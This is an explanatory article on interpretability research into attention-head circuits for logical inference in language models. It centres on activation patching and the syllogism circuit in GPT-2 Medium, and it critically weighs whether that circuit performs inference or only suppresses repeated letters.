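# Circuits for propositional and syllogistic inference in pretrained language models

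## Logical inference tasks and how a circuit is found

A circuit for logical inference is a group of components inside a language model that together perform a short deduction, such as the step from two premises to a conclusion. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and most current chatbots. Training adjusts a transformer's internal numbers until it predicts text well, and many of the resulting models complete simple arguments correctly even though nobody programmed rules of logic into them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the information that flows between them.

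A model might reach a correct conclusion by applying something like a general rule that works for any terms, or by continuing a pattern that was common in its training text. The output alone is often consistent with both explanations, which is the main reason to study the model's internals.

### Two small logic problems

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, with three terms shared among them. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave models a classic form of it with the last word missing:

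> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The valid completion is C. B is the middle term, which links the premises by appearing in both and does not belong in the conclusion. The prompt opens with "All A are B", so a model that simply repeated the text would wrongly write B again. Kim and colleagues count a completion as correct when the model gives C a higher probability than B. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it while giving some other word a higher probability than both.

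The second problem comes from propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "implies". *A Implies B* (2024), a study from Purdue University and Google, uses a template of rules, facts and a question. A typical prompt gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and ends with the question of whether C is true.

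The model sees a few solved examples and then writes a short proof, in this case "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." If A and B were both false, the expected answer for C would be "undetermined", because the rule applies only when A or B is true. The second rule is a distractor unless the question asks about E.

Writing even the first letter of the proof requires the model to identify the rule the question concerns, then the facts relevant to that rule, then the fact that determines the answer. *A Implies B* therefore examines the model just before it writes that letter. Another reason is that, on the "or" problems, every incorrect proof began with the wrong letter.

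The templates are bare because the experiments need pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one chosen spot, and such pairs are rare in ordinary prose. *A Implies B* does not use existing benchmarks of school mathematics and logic because their wording varies too much. Letters also limit the influence of general knowledge. A model may complete "all men are" with "mortal" because the phrase appeared often in its training data. Single letters are not perfectly neutral either, since C follows A and B in the alphabet, so Kim and colleagues draw three letters at random and use all six orderings.

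The task must also be suitably difficult. Studying a problem that needs only copying reveals little about inference, and in a long word problem the relevant computation is too hard to isolate. The propositional template is easy for a person, yet the Mistral and Gemma models in the study got only 70% to 86% of the proofs right. Because the tasks are so tightly controlled, researchers have to test a circuit found on one template before they can apply the result to others.

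### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The syllogism prompt above comes to 15 tokens, counting the full stops and the comma. At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

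$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Since the stream is a sum, one can ask what each component contributed to it, and much of circuit research depends on this.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position $t$ the head multiplies its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the products into attention weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$:

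$$a_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'} .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the values and output matrix determine what information it moves from those positions. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so (19,11) or 19.11 is head 11 in layer 19. In some newer models, several heads share each set of keys and values, two in Gemma-2-9B and four in Mistral-7B.

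The other part of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Induction heads, which also appear in the logic circuits, show how two heads can cooperate. In the sequence A B C A B, an example from Barez and colleagues, a plausible next token is C, because C followed B last time. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, has already stored at the position of C the information that the preceding token was B. At the second B, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to C and copies it forward. This mechanism doesn't depend on what the letters mean. In the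 syllogism, the same kind of copying favours the wrong answer, B, because B followed "all A are" near the start.

### Scoring the answer

To see whether a component matters, researchers need a number that moves when the answer changes. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. For the syllogism it is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B).$$

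The logit of C minus the logit of B equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 means C is about 7.4 times as probable as B.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures. It cancels out any effect that raises both candidates' logits equally, such as a general boost to capital letters. It also suits transformers because their components add to the logits. If a component adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and leaves the other unchanged, the difference rises by 2, whereas the probability may rise by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. However, the difference also grows when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that only damages the model can look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

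### Activation patching, step by step

An activation is any vector that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the output of one head at one position. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. For the syllogism it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and store its activations.
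2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer connect, and the logit difference between C and B should fall.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the stored output from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has climbed back, then repeat with the next head.

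GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so testing each one at each of the 15 positions would take 5,760 runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers often first test the whole residual stream at a given layer and position, then test single heads where they find an effect.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run and finds activations that are necessary for the behaviour. *A Implies B* uses noising. Its original prompt asks about C, for which the proof should begin with A. The altered prompt asks about E, for which the proof should begin with D. The researchers copy activations from the altered run into the original run and check whether the model's answer shifts from A towards D.

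Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so both studies rescale them. *A Implies B* takes the logit of the altered answer minus the logit of the original answer, averages it over the samples (60 in most of its experiments) and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{altered} - \text{original}} .$$

In an invented example, the difference is −4 on the original prompt, a clear preference for A, and +4 on the altered prompt, an equally clear preference for D. Patching one head into the original run changes the difference to −1, so the score is (−1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.375. The model would still write A because the difference is negative, but patching this head has moved the difference three eighths of the way to its value on the altered prompt. A measure that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed this head.

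A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it had the full effect of changing the prompt. Scores can fall below 0 when patching a head moves the output in the opposite direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same scale for denoising, with the corrupted run at 0 and full recovery at 1.

Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case in which two components, X and Y, feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either X or Y breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them both. Denoising misses them, because repairing only one in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour. If either one is enough, repairing X alone restores the behaviour, so denoising finds it, but noising misses it because Y still works when X is corrupted. Real models contain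 both arrangements, since some heads depend on one another in sequence and others take over when the usual head fails.

Denoising can also overstate the importance of late components. In the clean run, a head near the end of the model receives clean input from everything before it, so restoring its clean output may bring back the whole answer even if the head only passes on what earlier heads computed.

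### What the pair of prompts can reveal

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It misses every head that handles English grammar or predicts that a letter should come next, because those heads behave the same in both runs. The choice of corruption therefore determines which components patching can find, and the two logic studies use several corruptions.

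| Change to the prompt | Effect on the right answer | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the second B with a new letter (Kim and colleagues) | C no longer follows | Heads that use the link between the premises |
| Replace all the terms (Kim and colleagues) | The study keeps scoring the old letters | Heads that carry the identity of a term |
| Ask about E instead of C (*A Implies B*) | First letter changes from A to D | Any head on the route from question to answer |
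| Swap the order of the two rules (*A Implies B*) | None | Heads that find a rule by its position |
| Make A false and B true (*A Implies B*) | First letter changes from A to B | Heads that read the facts |

Swapping the positions of the rules leaves the right answer unchanged, but it can still show whether a head relies on its keys to find the right rule. The test patches only the head's keys at the rule positions, using those from the other prompt. The patched keys point to where the rule stood in that prompt, so a head that relies on them retrieves the wrong rule.

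Patching queries, keys and values separately is useful more generally. If patching only a head's query changes the score, where the head attends depends on what changed between the prompts. If only patching the value changes the score, the head attends to the same place in both runs but carries different information. Studies usually also report attention weights, which show where a head attends. These are only supporting evidence, because a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer.

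Patching results also depend on how the input is corrupted. An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of swapping the tokens. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to compare the two methods on factual recall, and found that the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. They recommend swapping tokens because noise gives the model input unlike anything it normally processes. The logic experiments described here all swap tokens or sentences.

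### Direct effects, indirect effects and path patching

If patching a head changes the answer, the head may write directly to the output or supply something that a later head uses. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases because every later component reacts to the patch.

*A Implies B* uses causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework, for such questions. The prompt is the cause, the logit difference is the outcome, and a chosen component is the mediator between them. Setting the component to its value from the altered prompt, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, measures the prompt's indirect effect, which is the part that passes through that component. The direct effect is the part that reaches the outcome by other routes. Circuit papers also use "direct effect" for a head's influence on the output that does not pass through another head.

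Path patching separates these routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study a circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers again take one head's output from a different prompt, but they pass it only to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the query of a particular later head. The other heads send the receiver what they would have sent without the patch. If the answer still shifts, the connection between sender and receiver matters. By repeating this from the output backwards, researchers can identify a circuit's edges as well as its nodes.

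Both Wang and colleagues and *A Implies B* let the MLPs respond during these interventions and count them as part of the direct connection between two heads, because MLPs don't move information between positions and so can't carry a rule or a fact across the prompt. This reasoning holds for routing, but the choice means that the resulting circuits consist of attention heads almost by construction, and the MLPs may still contribute to the computation. In GPT-2 small, removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

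### Removing components, and testing the whole circuit

Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other prompt, so it is the same operation as noising.

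The average depends on which prompts go into it. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name appears twice. Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

Researchers can use these tools to test a proposed circuit as a whole. A circuit is necessary if performance falls when they ablate it and leave the rest of the model intact. It is sufficient if performance holds when they ablate everything else. The necessity test is easy to pass, since even a head that helps the model read any text would pass it. Sufficiency is a stricter test because performance drops if the circuit leaves out a component the task needs.

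The logic studies test sufficiency in different ways. Kim and colleagues replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages. *A Implies B* freezes those heads at their values from the altered prompt and lets only the circuit's heads respond to the original one. It then divides the resulting logit difference by that of the untouched model. This ratio is 1 for a perfect circuit and about −1 for an empty one, because with an empty circuit every head keeps its value from the altered prompt and the model gives that prompt's answer.

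The second test is easier to pass in one respect, because the frozen heads still carry everything the two prompts share, including the solved examples and the list of facts. A high ratio therefore shows that the circuit can update the answer when the question changes, provided the rest of the model has processed its input as usual. *A Implies B* defends this by arguing that low-level processing of tokens isn't reasoning in the narrow sense, and that removing it could break any circuit. This is reasonable, but it means that the two papers use "sufficient" in different senses.

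Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. If the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit alone has 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour, and add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such figures.

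### The indirect-object circuit, the model for later work

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley developed much of this procedure on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Current models are much larger, but the logic studies adopted the group's methods and much of its vocabulary.

The task is to continue a sentence that names two people: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, in seven classes, and described the main route as follows:

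- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job by another route.
- At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read that record and change the queries of the name-mover heads, steering them away from John.
- The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

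To check the last step, the researchers fed names through the name-mover heads in isolation. For each of the three heads, the top five output tokens included the input name in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently pushed the model's output away from the right answer. Other heads, the backup name movers, did little until the researchers ablated the regular name movers, then took over their function. Ablation therefore makes a component with a backup look less important than it is. Besides faithfulness, the researchers tested whether the circuit was complete (it leaves out nothing that the model uses) and minimal (it contains nothing irrelevant), but it failed the hardest of their tests.

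Researchers still use the task as a standard exercise. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) ran it on three sizes of GPT-2 and on LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used it as a case study of whether circuits explain a model's errors. The task is familiar enough that chatbots can describe its circuit from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main groups of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

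The method in GPT-2 small is essentially to drop the name that occurs twice and output the other one. This involves little logical inference, but it would also solve the syllogism. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", A and B both appear twice and C only once, so a model that suppressed repeated letters would answer C without inferring anything from the premises. The propositional problem is less vulnerable to this shortcut. When the question is about C, the letters A, B, C and D each occur twice and E once, so the shortcut would give E, but the proof should begin with A.

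## The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Kim and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They knew of no earlier study of the mechanism behind syllogisms in a language model. On their account, the model first favours B, and other attention heads then lower B's score and copy C to the end of the prompt. The experiments support most of these steps fairly well. It is harder to say whether the steps amount to inference, because a model could also reach C by the shortcut of ruling out repeated letters.

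### The task and the model

Kim and colleagues call the three terms s (subject), m (middle term) and p (predicate). In the example, these are A, B and C. The model passes if it scores p above m. B is not strictly a false answer, since "all A are B" restates the first premise, but it counts as a failure because a syllogism should reach a new conclusion.

The letter version of the task has 90 prompts, built from 15 sets of three letters in all six orderings, so the prompts are not fully independent. Within a set, each letter is B as often as it is C. If the model scored Q above J regardless of the prompt, that preference would therefore cancel out of the average logit difference.

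To choose a model, Kim and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on syllogisms written with letters and on two sets written with real words. Average performance rose by 439% between the small and the medium model. They chose GPT-2 Medium as a compromise because it performed much better than the small model but its 384 attention heads were still few enough to search one by one.

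GPT-2 Medium has a modest accuracy of 67% on this form of syllogism, according to the paper, while a model with no preference between B and C would get about 50%. All the experiments use the same 90 prompts, so the averages appear to mix the two thirds that the model gets right with the third that it gets wrong. A circuit based on such averages describes a tendency of the model, and the computation may differ from prompt to prompt.

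### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Kim and colleagues used denoising with two corruptions of the prompt. One of them, middle-term corruption, replaces the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", so that B is the only valid completion. If restoring one head's clean output raises C relative to B, that head depends in some way on the match between the two Bs.

However, this swap breaks the logical link between the premises and also stops B from being a repeated letter. A head that only detected repetition would therefore show up in the test as clearly as one that linked the premises.

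All-term corruption replaces all three letters, for instance with

> All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are

while the score remains logit(C) − logit(B). This looks odd at first, since neither letter is in the prompt. The point is that the difference should start near zero on average, and that any information about B or C must have come in with the patch. If the patched head carries C to the output, the difference rises. If it carries B, the difference falls, and if it lowers B, the difference rises.

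All-term corruption produces a valid syllogism, so it can't isolate the heads that check whether the premises connect. It instead finds heads that carry information about particular letters.

### From B to C in four phases

The computation happens mainly at three positions in the prompt: the second B, the C that follows it, and the final "are", where the model predicts the next word. Kim and colleagues divide it into four phases, which they call long induction, duplication, suppression and mover.

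Long induction favours the wrong letter, B, which would repeat the first premise. At the final "are", an ordinary induction head would find earlier occurrences of "are" and copy what came next. One is followed by B and the other by C, so matching that word alone would favour neither. Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 nevertheless attend strongly to the first B. Kim and colleagues infer that these heads match the pair "A are", which has occurred only once before, with help from earlier previous-token heads such as 8.1.

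Duplication takes place at the second B, where heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend back to the full stop after the first B. A previous-token head has probably stored information at that full stop that the preceding token was B. The match is useful in this circuit because it marks B as a letter that has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job in the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

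Suppression happens two tokens later, at C, where head 11.10 attends back to the second B and adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers B's score.

In the mover phase, heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend from the final "are" to C and copy it. They read the residual stream at C, so they can pick up 11.10's signal against B along with the letter. Head 19.1 attends to the second B and A and lowers B's score at the output.

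| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Second B | Full stop after the first B | Mark B as repeated |
| 11.10 | C | Second B | Lowers B |
| 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Final "are" | First B | Raise B |
| 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Final "are" | C | Raise C |
| 19.1 | Final "are" | Second B and A | Lowers B |
| 17.2, 23.10 | Final "are" | Mostly tokens other than C | Raise B |

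Patching the residual stream at the final "are" showed the switch from B to C. Under all-term corruption, patching in clean activations pushed the output towards B from about layer 10 onwards and towards C from about layer 14.

The order of the phases does not quite match the order of computation, because part of the mechanism for lowering B runs before the model begins to favour B. The induction heads that mark B as repeated are in layers 5 to 7, and the long-induction heads are in layers 9 to 12. Head 11.10 is in the same layer as one of the long-induction heads, but it acts at a different position.

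### The evidence for head 11.10

Kim and colleagues have several independent pieces of evidence for the suppression step. When they patched heads one at a time under middle-term corruption, 11.10 and 19.1 stood out as helping the right answer. When they patched the residual stream, they found that the relevant information moves from the position of the second B to the position of C at around the layer where 11.10 operates, so that head is the obvious candidate for moving it.

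The attention weights are consistent with this, but they would be weak evidence on their own. C attended most to the second B, with an average weight of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Attention spread evenly over the nine tokens up to and including C would give each a weight of 0.11.

The researchers then used path patching with noising and found that head 11.10 depended strongly on heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2. They inspected the attention patterns of these four heads by hand and recognised them as induction heads.

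All this shows that 11.10 takes information about B to the position of C. To find out what the head does with the information, Kim and colleagues examined its weights. They multiplied four matrices:

$$M = W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U .$$

$W_E$ turns a token into its initial vector, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ converts a vector into logits. Each entry of $M$ is how much the head would raise one token's logit when it attends to another token. For the 26 capital letters, this gives a 26 × 26 grid whose diagonal holds each letter's effect on its own logit.

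The diagonal was clearly negative for head 11.10, meaning that attending to a letter lowers that letter's score, whereas a copying head would have a positive diagonal. This is good evidence because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. But it is approximate, because the product leaves out layer normalization (a rescaling step) and uses each letter's initial vector, even though the residual stream has changed a good deal by layer 11.

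The evidence for the circuit is weakest after head 11.10. This head writes its output at C, but the model predicts the answer six tokens later, at the final "are". Lowering B at C therefore has no effect on the answer unless another head carries the signal forward. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is crucial if later heads carry the information to the last token. Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend to C, which makes them plausible carriers. However, the paper's path patching traces what flows into 11.10, and the evidence for the step from 11.10 to these mover heads is mainly where they attend.

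### Selecting the mover heads

To find the heads that carry letters to the end of the prompt, Kim and colleagues patched only the values of each head under all-term corruption. Changing the letters changes the content that a head picks up, but the terms stay in the same places, so the queries and keys should change little.

They gave each head a patching score S for all positions together, and scores for the positions of the individual terms. From these they computed

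$$\text{PPD} = |S_{p}| - |S_{m_1} + S_{m_2}| ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two occurrences of the middle term. A positive value means that the head mainly carries information from C, and a negative value that it mainly carries information from B. Combined with the sign of S, this gives four types. A head that raises the logit difference and reads from C is probably copying C, while one that raises it and reads from B is probably suppressing B. A head that lowers the difference and reads from B is probably copying B. In principle there could also be heads that read from C and suppress it, but none reached the final list.

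The list contains the heads whose absolute score exceeded the mean by two standard deviations:

$$|S_h| > \mu + 2\sigma .$$

Nine of the 384 heads passed. The selection rule picks out extreme heads, so it would pick some out in almost any model. It also leaves out heads that have small effects individually but matter together.

Five of the nine heads favour B. Three are the long-induction heads, and the other two, 17.2 and 23.10, come later. Head 23.10 is in the last layer, well after the correction is supposed to have happened, so the account in which later layers repair an early mistake is somewhat too simple.

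The paper is also inconsistent about one head, even in its current version. The main list of movers and the appendix on their selection give 11.1, but the paragraph on long induction gives 11.11. The 11.11 is most likely a misprint, because Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), who studied the same model on other tasks in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, list 11.1 among its induction heads.

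### Removing heads and rewording the prompts

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole with mean ablation, in two cumulative series. To test necessity, they started from the full model and replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with their averages, one head after another, from the late layers to the early ones. The logit difference fell as they went, even though the circuit includes heads that favour B, whose removal should raise it. The heads that favour C evidently outweigh them.

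The sufficiency test kept the heads outside the circuit at their averages and restored the circuit's own heads from the early layers to the late ones. By the end, the logit difference had fully returned to the original model's level. The paper's formula for this procedure probably contains a mistake. Taken literally, it ends with every head in the model restored, which would guarantee full recovery. But the paper's text describes restoring only the circuit's heads, and recovery was incomplete on real-word syllogisms with false premises, which could not happen if every head were restored.

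Full recovery is a strong result for a circuit this small, but it concerns only the attention heads, since the MLPs stayed intact throughout. The circuit's average can also match the full model's if the circuit leaves out some heads that favour C and others that favour B, and their effects cancel out.

The choice of average matters more, and the paper doesn't specify which prompts the averages cover. Every one of the 90 prompts repeats a letter at the same place. If the averages were taken over these prompts, position by position, the averaged heads would no longer carry the letter's identity but could still signal that the letter at this position is a repeat. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences without a repeated name. If Kim and colleagues did not, the heads outside the circuit may have kept supplying part of what the circuit is supposed to compute by itself.

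They also checked whether the circuit depends on the wording of the prompts. One test used numbers in place of letters, and another changed the quantifier and verb, so that "All ... are" became, for example, "Each ... is". The circuit remained both necessary and sufficient in each case, which rules out a mechanism that works only for capital letters or only for the word "all". But both changes preserve the order of the terms and the repetition of the middle term.

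### Inferring C or dropping the repeated letters

Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as internal error correction, in which a set of heads counteracts the model's tendency to repeat the first premise. They regard it as independent of content because it works for arbitrary letters, but they do not think it uses general, abstract logical primitives. They found nothing in the model that corresponds to the rule "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C".

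That is a fair description of the heads, but the shortcut of dropping repeated letters fits them too. Each of the three terms in a complete syllogism appears exactly twice, so deleting the last word leaves the missing term as the only one that appears once. Choosing that term gives the right answer on all 90 prompts and on every other valid two-premise syllogism with the last term missing, so testing the circuit on further valid forms cannot rule out the shortcut.

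The circuit contains much of what the shortcut would need. Four heads detect that B is repeated, and head 11.10 suppresses it. Head 19.1 attends to B and A, the two letters that occur twice.

Many heads in the syllogism circuit also do this kind of work in tasks that involve no logic. Nine of them recur in the tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied. Seven of these (5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2, 9.9, 11.1 and 14.14) appear in a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Head 15.14 copies names and colours. Head 19.1 had the largest effect of any head when the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence. It attended to the repeated name and made the model less likely to output it.

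Merullo and colleagues also tested head 19.1 directly by giving the model a list of three coloured objects, asking for the colour of one, and forcing the head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. Head 19.1 seems to lower the logits of whatever tokens it attends to, across tasks. Head 11.10 is a partial exception to the overlap, because heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 inhibit the repeated name in Merullo and colleagues' circuit.

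Copying and suppression can compete in a task that needs no inference. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked the Pythia models' performance on the name task during training and found that they preferred the repeated name early on. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, well below chance. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that suppresses it in the finished model gave it less than 1% of its attention. Moving that head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

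Dahiya and Blondin also checked whether the right name gained on a third name that was not in the prompt, a safeguard that would be useful for the syllogism too. Kim and colleagues score only C against B, so their measure can't distinguish a model that has arrived at C from one that has merely ruled out B. However, the heads that copy C suggest that the model does both.

This evidence doesn't rule out that GPT-2 Medium is making an inference. Any mechanism for logic has to consist of simpler operations, and general-purpose heads could well perform them. In the syllogism, the shared term B connects A to C and doesn't appear in the conclusion, so cancelling the repeated letter and naming the one that remains is a correct procedure for this form.

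The difference would show on prompts where repetition and logic give different answers. The last two rows below are invented examples, and the study includes no prompts like them. Each prompt continues with "Therefore, all A are".

| Premises | What follows | Letters mentioned once |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B. All B are C. | C (or B, as a restatement) | C |
| All A are B. All D are C. | B | B, C and D |
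| All A are B. All C are B. | B | C |
| All A are B. All B are C. All D are C. | C (or B, as a restatement) | D |

The top two rows, the clean prompt and the middle-term corruption, cannot distinguish the logical explanation from the repetition-based one. Changing the second B to D removes both reasons for preferring C to B, so the logit difference should fall under either explanation. The two rows do count against a third possibility, that the model simply copies the letter at the end of the second premise. That letter is C in both prompts, so copying it would give C both times and leave nothing for patching to restore.

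In the third row, a model that had learned only to avoid repeated letters would answer C, which doesn't follow. (All cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but cats are not dogs.) The circuit's answer is harder to predict. A head can attend only to earlier tokens, and C comes before the second B, so head 11.10 could not write its signal against B at C. Head 19.1 could still lower B from the end of the prompt, while the long-induction heads would push towards B, which is correct here. The circuit is thus somewhat sensitive to the order of the terms, unlike the simple shortcut. Running GPT-2 Medium on such prompts would be an easy way to find out whether that is enough to keep it from drawing the invalid conclusion.

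## The syllogism circuit in other argument forms and other models

Kim and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 Medium using one argument form, called Barbara ("All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C"). They then tested the same attention heads on every other form that is valid without extra assumptions, and looked for similar heads in other models. The circuit carries over to a few closely related forms. The evidence for other models is much more limited because they did not run the full set of tests on any of them.

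### Fifteen valid forms

The form of a syllogism depends on the type of each statement ("all", "no", "some" or "some ... not") and on the order of the terms in the premises. Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms, but nine of them assume that the things under discussion exist. In an example from *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), if all unicorns are hairy animals, traditional logic lets one conclude that some unicorns are hairy animals. Modern logic does not, since there may be no unicorns. Logicians call the other 15 forms unconditionally valid because they don't need this assumption.

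Kim and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium all 15 with the last term missing. The valid answer is C every time. The researchers scored the model as before and repeated the ablation tests of necessity and sufficiency. These are eight of the 15 results:

| Form | Premises | End of prompt | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | some A are | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
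| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | some A are | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | all A are | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | no A are | 0.59 | Yes | No |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | some A are | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. | some A are not | 0.18 | Yes | No |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | no A are | 0.08 | No | No |
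| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | no A are | 0.04 | No | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model reaches an accuracy of at least 60%. Their results support this, but only four forms meet that threshold: Datisi, Dimaris, Barbara and Disamis (68%). They found the circuit on one of these, so only three forms are new tests of the claim. All four are affirmative, meaning they contain neither "no" nor "not".

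The claim is also sensitive to the cutoff. Celarent fails the sufficiency test at an accuracy of 0.59. If the study used 90 prompts for this form, as it did elsewhere, that is 53 right answers, and one more would have raised the accuracy to exactly 60% and made the claim false.

The circuit is sufficient for all five affirmative forms and for none of the ten negative ones. Its sufficiency is more closely related to this distinction than to the model's accuracy. On Darii, the fifth affirmative form, the model is right only 43% of the time and on average prefers B, the wrong answer. The circuit counts as sufficient there because it reproduces that preference. These results are good evidence that these heads drive the model's behaviour on affirmative syllogisms, but not that they produce correct inference.

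### The rule of picking the unrepeated letter

GPT-2 Medium does not consistently use the shortcut of naming the unrepeated letter, which would give the right answer in all 15 forms. Its accuracy averages about 40% over these forms, worse than choosing between B and C at random. On Camestres, it scores B above C in 96% of prompts.

The same failures are evidence against a general ability to infer, since C is also the logically correct answer every time. The model's answer on Camestres is arguably defensible, because "no A are B" restates the first premise. But the first premise of Cesare is "All A are B", and in 92% of prompts the model prefers to continue "Therefore, no A are" with B, which contradicts that premise (as long as there are any As).

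A weaker version of the shortcut is still possible, in which the model suppresses repeated letters only when they are in the right positions. The 15 forms allow a fairly good test of this idea, because some of them differ only in the order of two terms. "Some A are B" means the same as "some B are A", and "no B are C" means the same as "no C are B". Swapping the terms in such a premise changes the form but not what follows from it, so a model that reasoned from the meaning should do equally well on both versions.

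| Premise turned round | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| First, from A–B to B–A | Darii, 0.43 | Datisi, 0.84 |
| First, from A–B to B–A | Ferio, 0.18 | Ferison, 0.53 |
| First, from A–B to B–A | Festino, 0.09 | Fresison, 0.53 |
| First, from A–B to B–A | Camestres, 0.04 | Camenes, 0.24 |
| Second, from B–C to C–B | Celarent, 0.59 | Cesare, 0.08 |
| Second, from B–C to C–B | Ferio, 0.18 | Festino, 0.09 |
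| Second, from B–C to C–B | Ferison, 0.53 | Fresison, 0.53 |
| Second, from B–C to C–B | Disamis, 0.68 | Dimaris, 0.68 |

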